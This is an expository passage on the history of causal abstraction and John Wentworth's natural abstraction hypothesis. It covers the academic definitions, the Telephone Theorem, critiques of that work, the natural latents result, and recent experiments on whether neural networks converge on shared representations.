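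The question is less settled in the published literature. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) say that some strong abstractions aren't constructive, and give examples in which concepts don't line up with individual variables. In one, the low-level variables are A and B and the concepts are A + B and A − B. Setting A + B to 1 while leaving A − B open would require an intervention that fixes the sum of A and B but neither variable. Beckers and Halpern's interventions only set variables to values, so this example isn't strong in their sense. Another example fits three concepts into two dimensions. Some combinations of high-level values then never occur, which violates the requirement that τ reach every high-level state.

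The rotated concepts would qualify under a looser definition. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) allow low-level interventions that change how variables depend on one another. They note that strong abstractions then generally allow high-level variables with overlapping parts. They prove the easy direction, that constructive abstractions are strong. Constructive abstraction is still the most common kind, according to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025).

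### The same difficulties in academic research

This academic work developed independently of Wentworth's. Beckers and Halpern's paper came out before his first posts on the subject, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, trace the idea of grouping variables back to Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. These sources show the academic work influencing Wentworth, who read and reviewed its definitions. The definitions test a summary that someone has already proposed, whereas Wentworth wanted to know which summaries a system makes natural. In 2020 that question led him toward information that stays relevant far away.

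Still, both lines of work ran into the same problems, one of which is that real abstractions are rarely exact. In June 2019, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* to measure how far apart the two routes end up. For example, if the heaters add 3 and 3.2 degrees, a high-level model that assumes 3.1 for each is off by at most 0.1. They proved that when each high-level variable has its own group, we can always split such an approximation into two steps. We first replace the low-level model with a similar one, here a room with two 3.1-degree heaters, and then abstract exactly.

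Eberhardt's student thought the most useful idea in that paper was a probability distribution over interventions. A model of a room's temperature doesn't need to account for someone freezing one half and burning the other so that the average stays the same, if such interventions are so unlikely that they add little to the expected error.

The 3-degree and 5-degree heaters need a different treatment because their effects differ too much for the difference to count as an error. Xia and Bareinboim designed their projected abstractions for such cases. In their example, two insurance companies sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. They approve 90% of claims under one cheap plan and 10% under the other, so "give this customer a cheap plan" has no single effect. A projected abstraction picks one of the cheap plans at random, in the proportions in which each company sells them. One company sells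 the 90% plan to 80% of its cheap-plan customers and the other to 20%, so their approval rates for cheap plans are 74% and 26%. If customers are split equally between the companies, the overall rate is 50%.

The high-level model needs a new arrow directly from the company to approval. In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the choice of plan, but "cheap" no longer specifies which plan the customer has. Losing information can therefore create arrows that don't exist at the low level, even in a system with no map or controller. The answer also depends on how we choose the random plan, which the general definition doesn't specify.

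Englberger and Dhami's work is relevant to the other half of the medical sensor problem, which is that an average can lose information about the heart rate. They distinguish two reasons for merging low-level values: the values have the same effects, or their causes influence them in the same way. The usual definitions require only that the values have the same effects. Merging values for the second reason requires the summary to be a sufficient statistic, as in Wentworth's repair of the sensor model.

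Overlapping parts matter most in practice in neural networks. Researchers can inspect and change every variable in a network, but its concepts are often spread across many neurons. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes what a network computes. One of their examples is a tiny network that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Before computing the output, it rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees and stores the result in two neurons, so each neuron contains some of both inputs.

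To test the description, we can run the network on the inputs (0, 1) and replace its internal record of the first input with the one from a run on (1, 0). The network should then behave as if both inputs were 1. If we copy the first neuron's raw value, the output is 0, because that neuron isn't a record of the first input alone. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the output is 1, as the simple algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. It uses a change of variables to give each concept a separate part, much as Wentworth had moved from particles to places in his fluid example.

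## 2020 to 2026: from causal models to the natural abstraction hypothesis

The repaired sensor node kept everything that mattered to the variables next to it. In January 2020 Wentworth relaxed that requirement. Pick a variable X and a set of variables around it, then replace X with a summary f(X) that keeps only what matters outside that set:

P[outside variables | f(X)] = P[outside variables | X]

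In a digital circuit, a wire's exact voltage affects the components beside it, but further away only whether it is "high" or "low" matters. A model that keeps only "high" or "low" therefore can't predict how the voltages of two neighbouring wires are related, but it can still predict the circuit's output.

Variables that used to depend on X now receive only the summary f(X), but they still need a value for X. Wentworth let them use any value that fits the summary, as long as they all use the same one. For example, if X can be -1, 0 or 1 and the summary is X², then when the summary is 1, the dependent variables can all use 1 or all use -1. If some used 1 and others used -1, they could produce results that no single value of X would give.

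### Forgetting where a chain started

Wentworth worked through the idea on a Markov chain, a system that jumps at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. His chain had six states, but two of them, 5 and 6, are enough to show what happens. He gave no exact probabilities, so the ones here are illustrative. From state 5, the chain goes to 6 with probability 0.9 and stays at 5 with probability 0.1. From state 6, it always goes back to 5.

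| Steps later | Chance of being in 6 if it started in 6 | Chance of being in 6 if it started in 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.005 |

The gap after m steps is exactly 0.9^m. If the chance of being in state 6 is p now, it is 0.9 × (1 − p) after the next step, so each step multiplies the size of the gap between any two starting points by 0.9.

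Now suppose states 5 and 6 are merged into one state, B, which later variables treat as 6. If the chain is in state 6, it must be in 5 one step later, and it returns to 6 on the step after that with probability 0.9. The merged model records only "B" at the middle step, treats it as 6, and so predicts that the chain will certainly be in 5 on the next step. This two-step prediction is badly wrong, but a prediction fifty steps past the merged variable is off by only about 0.005.

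States 2, 3 and 4 form a second group, and a chain that enters either group never leaves it. The summary includes which group the chain is in, because that matters forever. Without the random pause at state 5, the chain would alternate strictly between states 5 and 6. Its starting state would then matter at any distance, so merging the two states would never be safe.

### Information at a distance

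By March 2020 this had become a general account of abstraction. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* describes abstraction as keeping the information that is relevant to things far away and throwing out the rest. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the voltages in the processor, because they affect things more than a few microns away only through the numbers. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points. A driver's route out of San Francisco affects the Los Angeles end of the trip only through the choice of highway and the time of arrival.

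"Far away" can mean distance in space, in time or along the arrows of a causal diagram. For planning, the post adds a condition on interventions: any two settings of X with the same summary must have the same effect on distant variables, even if we also intervene on some of those variables. The driver can then plan to "reach the highway by noon" and work out the details later.

*Public Static* restated the main condition in June as P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)] for every Y that isn't too close to X. Noise in the variables between X and Y wipes out the fine detail. Distance now determines which queries count, which gives another answer to the charge of cheating. Wentworth also applied the condition to all parts of a system at once, so that the details of far-apart parts are independent given their summaries. For interventions, he allowed the weaker rule from the fluid example, which chooses the low-level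 state at random.

One reader asked how the account handles "row hammer", an attack in which a program reads the same row of memory so fast that bits flip in neighboring rows. Electrical details that normally stay local then affect the software. The condition describes how a system usually behaves, and attackers look for exceptions. Wentworth later said that a good theory should let us detect when a change in circumstances has broken an abstraction.

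Causality had also become less central. A reader of *Public Static* asked how a software object that bundles an email address with a password could count as an abstraction, since it discards nothing. Wentworth replied that months earlier he had drafted several posts defining abstraction through transformations of causal models, and that this kind of bundling was one of the two main ones. He had since decided that the defining feature of abstraction was throwing away information, and that bundling was often a first step.

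### The hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis had its name by April 2021, when Wentworth announced a project to test it. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
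- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.

Only the first of these claims develops an idea from the 2019 posts, which had already called some summaries a property of the territory. The hypothesis is relevant to AI alignment because of the other two, which are about minds. People care about trees, cars and other people, but nobody knows how to define those in terms of atoms. If an AI learned the same concepts, its designers could direct it toward things people value without having to define them.

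That hope predates the project. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth estimated a roughly 10% chance that AI would turn out aligned if developers simply kept adding data and computing power. Much of the argument depended on whether a system trained to predict the world would learn human values along the way.

Wentworth planned to simulate realistic systems, compute which information survives at a distance, and check whether people would recognise the result. He would then train different learning systems on the same simulations and see whether they found the same summaries. His final goal was an "abstraction thermometer", a tool to find the abstractions in any environment and display them in a standard form.

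His first attempt, that same month, used randomly connected networks in which each variable was a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. The connection between two distant regions of about 110 variables each had only 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counted, and two of the three main dimensions stayed the same when he replaced one of the regions with another. This result fits abstractability, but the experiment couldn't test the second claim because nobody has everyday concepts for parts of a random network. The linear method later proved unproductive.

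### Sailors, snow and pixels

Several readers of the project post doubted convergence because people, who have nearly identical brains, already disagree about concepts. For example, some ancient cultures had no zero. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency harbour, although it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators had just as much trouble with Western maps.

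Wentworth replied that values and surroundings affect which natural abstractions a mind uses, but not which ones exist. People on a tropical island may never form the concept of snow, but if they do, it will be the same concept everyone else has, because there is no continuous range of almost-snow concepts to choose from. He cited the way people learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every slightly different meaning. This is good evidence that people share a short list of candidate meanings, but weaker evidence about other minds, since the list could come from human brains.

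*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) uses a small game to argue the point about goals. Two identical programs can flip the pixels of a 6-by-6 grid between black and white. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and the other for black pixels in the central square and white pixels around the edge. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "centre" and "edge".

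In response, Wentworth accepted that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to show that systems with different goals don't converge. But he limited the prediction to systems with fairly general abilities. Weaker ones might use different subsets of the natural abstractions, as people did before they had instruments for infrared and radio. The pixel game is also a poor counterexample because its pixels don't affect one another, so the grid has no information at a distance to summarise, and only the scoring rule makes one grouping better than another.

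The same reasoning is a problem for the intended use, though. If a concept exists because of somebody's goals or instincts, the structure of the world won't lead an AI to it. One reader thought this more likely for "justice" than for "tree", and another later made the same point about "love" and "humor". These are the concepts an AI would most need to share with people to understand their values.

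### What the theorems left out

In August 2021 Wentworth proved what he called the Telephone Theorem, which describes information passing along a chain of variables, like a message in the children's game. The amount of information each variable carries about the first can't increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each link passes along nearly all the information it receives about the first variable. Whatever survives a long chain is therefore almost perfectly conserved, like the energy of a gas or the group in the Markov chain.

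Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out a full proof in 2023, as part of a long review of Wentworth's work. They thought there had been real conceptual progress, but found four gaps between the mathematics and the hypothesis:

- The theorem describes a limit at infinite distance, and useful concepts apply at finite ones. A gear's speed of rotation matters a few feet away and is lost in noise in another galaxy.
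- The definitions depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position then reveals which side the other is on. If we describe the pair by its midpoint and separation instead, the two variables may have nothing in common.
- Information theory ignores how hard information is to extract, the difficulty that a reader had already raised about encryption.
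- No theorem showed that the surviving information is small, though Wentworth had described that claim as basically proven.

They also found it worrying that two years of theory had produced no major experiment. Wentworth agreed about the finite case and the encoding of information, and said he had been "a bit overexcited" about how much he had proved. He still disagreed about variables, arguing that physics is local and so gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. Jenner wasn't convinced, since physicists use midpoints and separations all the time. On experiments, Wentworth mentioned some simple checks on small image-recognition networks and said he was trying to find the right answers quickly, without stopping to make each step defensible.

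Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged the work more harshly. He liked Wentworth's intuitions but found the technical results "oversold and underwhelming". One theorem, about information that many parts of a system share, required infinitely many variables. Soares asked how it could help anyone understand windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Another theorem was supposed to explain why the world has simple summaries, but it assumed that a small summary exists. Wentworth conceded that this was "a great big gap".

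### Two conditions for a shared concept

The best answer to the complaint about infinity is a later result on *natural latents*. (A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations.) In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) considered two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X1 and X2, but may explain them with different latents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had made famous the problem that models can make all the same predictions and have nothing in common internally. Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent contains hers.

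A natural latent Λ has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, X1 tells us nothing more about X2.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out Λ from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk gives a good estimate of the temperature, and the molecular details of the two chunks are independent given the temperature.

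Both agents' latents have to satisfy mediation, because each is meant to explain everything that connects X1 and X2. If Alice's latent is also redundant, meaning it can be worked out from either X1 or X2 alone, then it is something they share. Everything they share has to pass through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever else it includes. Alice can be certain of translation only if her latent is redundant, because Bob could have used either X1 or X2 as his latent, since each trivially explains the connection.

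The theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Soares couldn't get a definite number like this for a finite system from the earlier theorem.

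The Markov chain shows why distance matters. Here the latent is the group, and the two parts of the world are the chain's state now and its state later. Either state reveals the group, so redundancy holds exactly. If the chain is equally likely to start in 5 or 6, its state two steps later still contains about 0.55 bits about where in the group it started, so mediation fails. After fifty steps only about 0.00002 bits remain, and the group is very nearly a natural latent.

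Some of the 2023 objections still apply. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents already agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2, which was the point in dispute about particles. A translation can exist and still take far too much computation to find. Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't establish how often they occur in the world or whether they match human words.

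In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold, arguably the only rigorous one so far, and says that his main effort has moved to finding the next. The theory specifies which information a high-level model should contain, but little about how to represent it or what laws connect the high-level variables. He also does not know how to sample a realistic low-level state that fits a given high-level one, which his 2020 rule for interventions requires. A reader objected that he was again building a general theory from a handful of examples, and lumping particular objects together with categories such as "tree". *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers are working on these problems.

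### Do AI systems learn the same concepts?

Most of the experimental evidence now comes from machine-learning researchers testing a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the idea that neural networks represent the world in more similar ways as they get larger, even when some learn from images and others from text. This would suggest that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

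*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tests how far the similarity goes in language models. It compares their internal states using a standard measure called CKA (centered kernel alignment). Researchers give two models the same inputs, measure how similar each model's internal states are for each pair of inputs, and check whether the two patterns match. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and scores near 0 mean almost none. The score was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards, so the models encoded their inputs in much the same way but then used them differently.

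The first number is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about how minds summarise the world and doesn't require them to reach the same decisions. But a high overall score can hide disagreement about individual concepts. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human concepts that way even if nothing in the physical world favoured those concepts.

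Agreement may also be looser than the original hypothesis implied. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates whether networks agree on how items are related from whether they agree on the distances between them, which earlier comparisons had mixed together. The relations converge more than the distances do, and the pattern also appears in models of video and text. Natural latents give no reason to expect closer agreement, since the theorem guarantees only that one agent's variable is a function of the other's, and a function can stretch distances in any way.

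*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to. These comparisons start from the networks, so they can show that two systems agree without showing that the world caused the agreement. Wentworth's 2021 plan would have started with a simulated world, computing its natural abstractions and then looking for them inside the networks trained on it.
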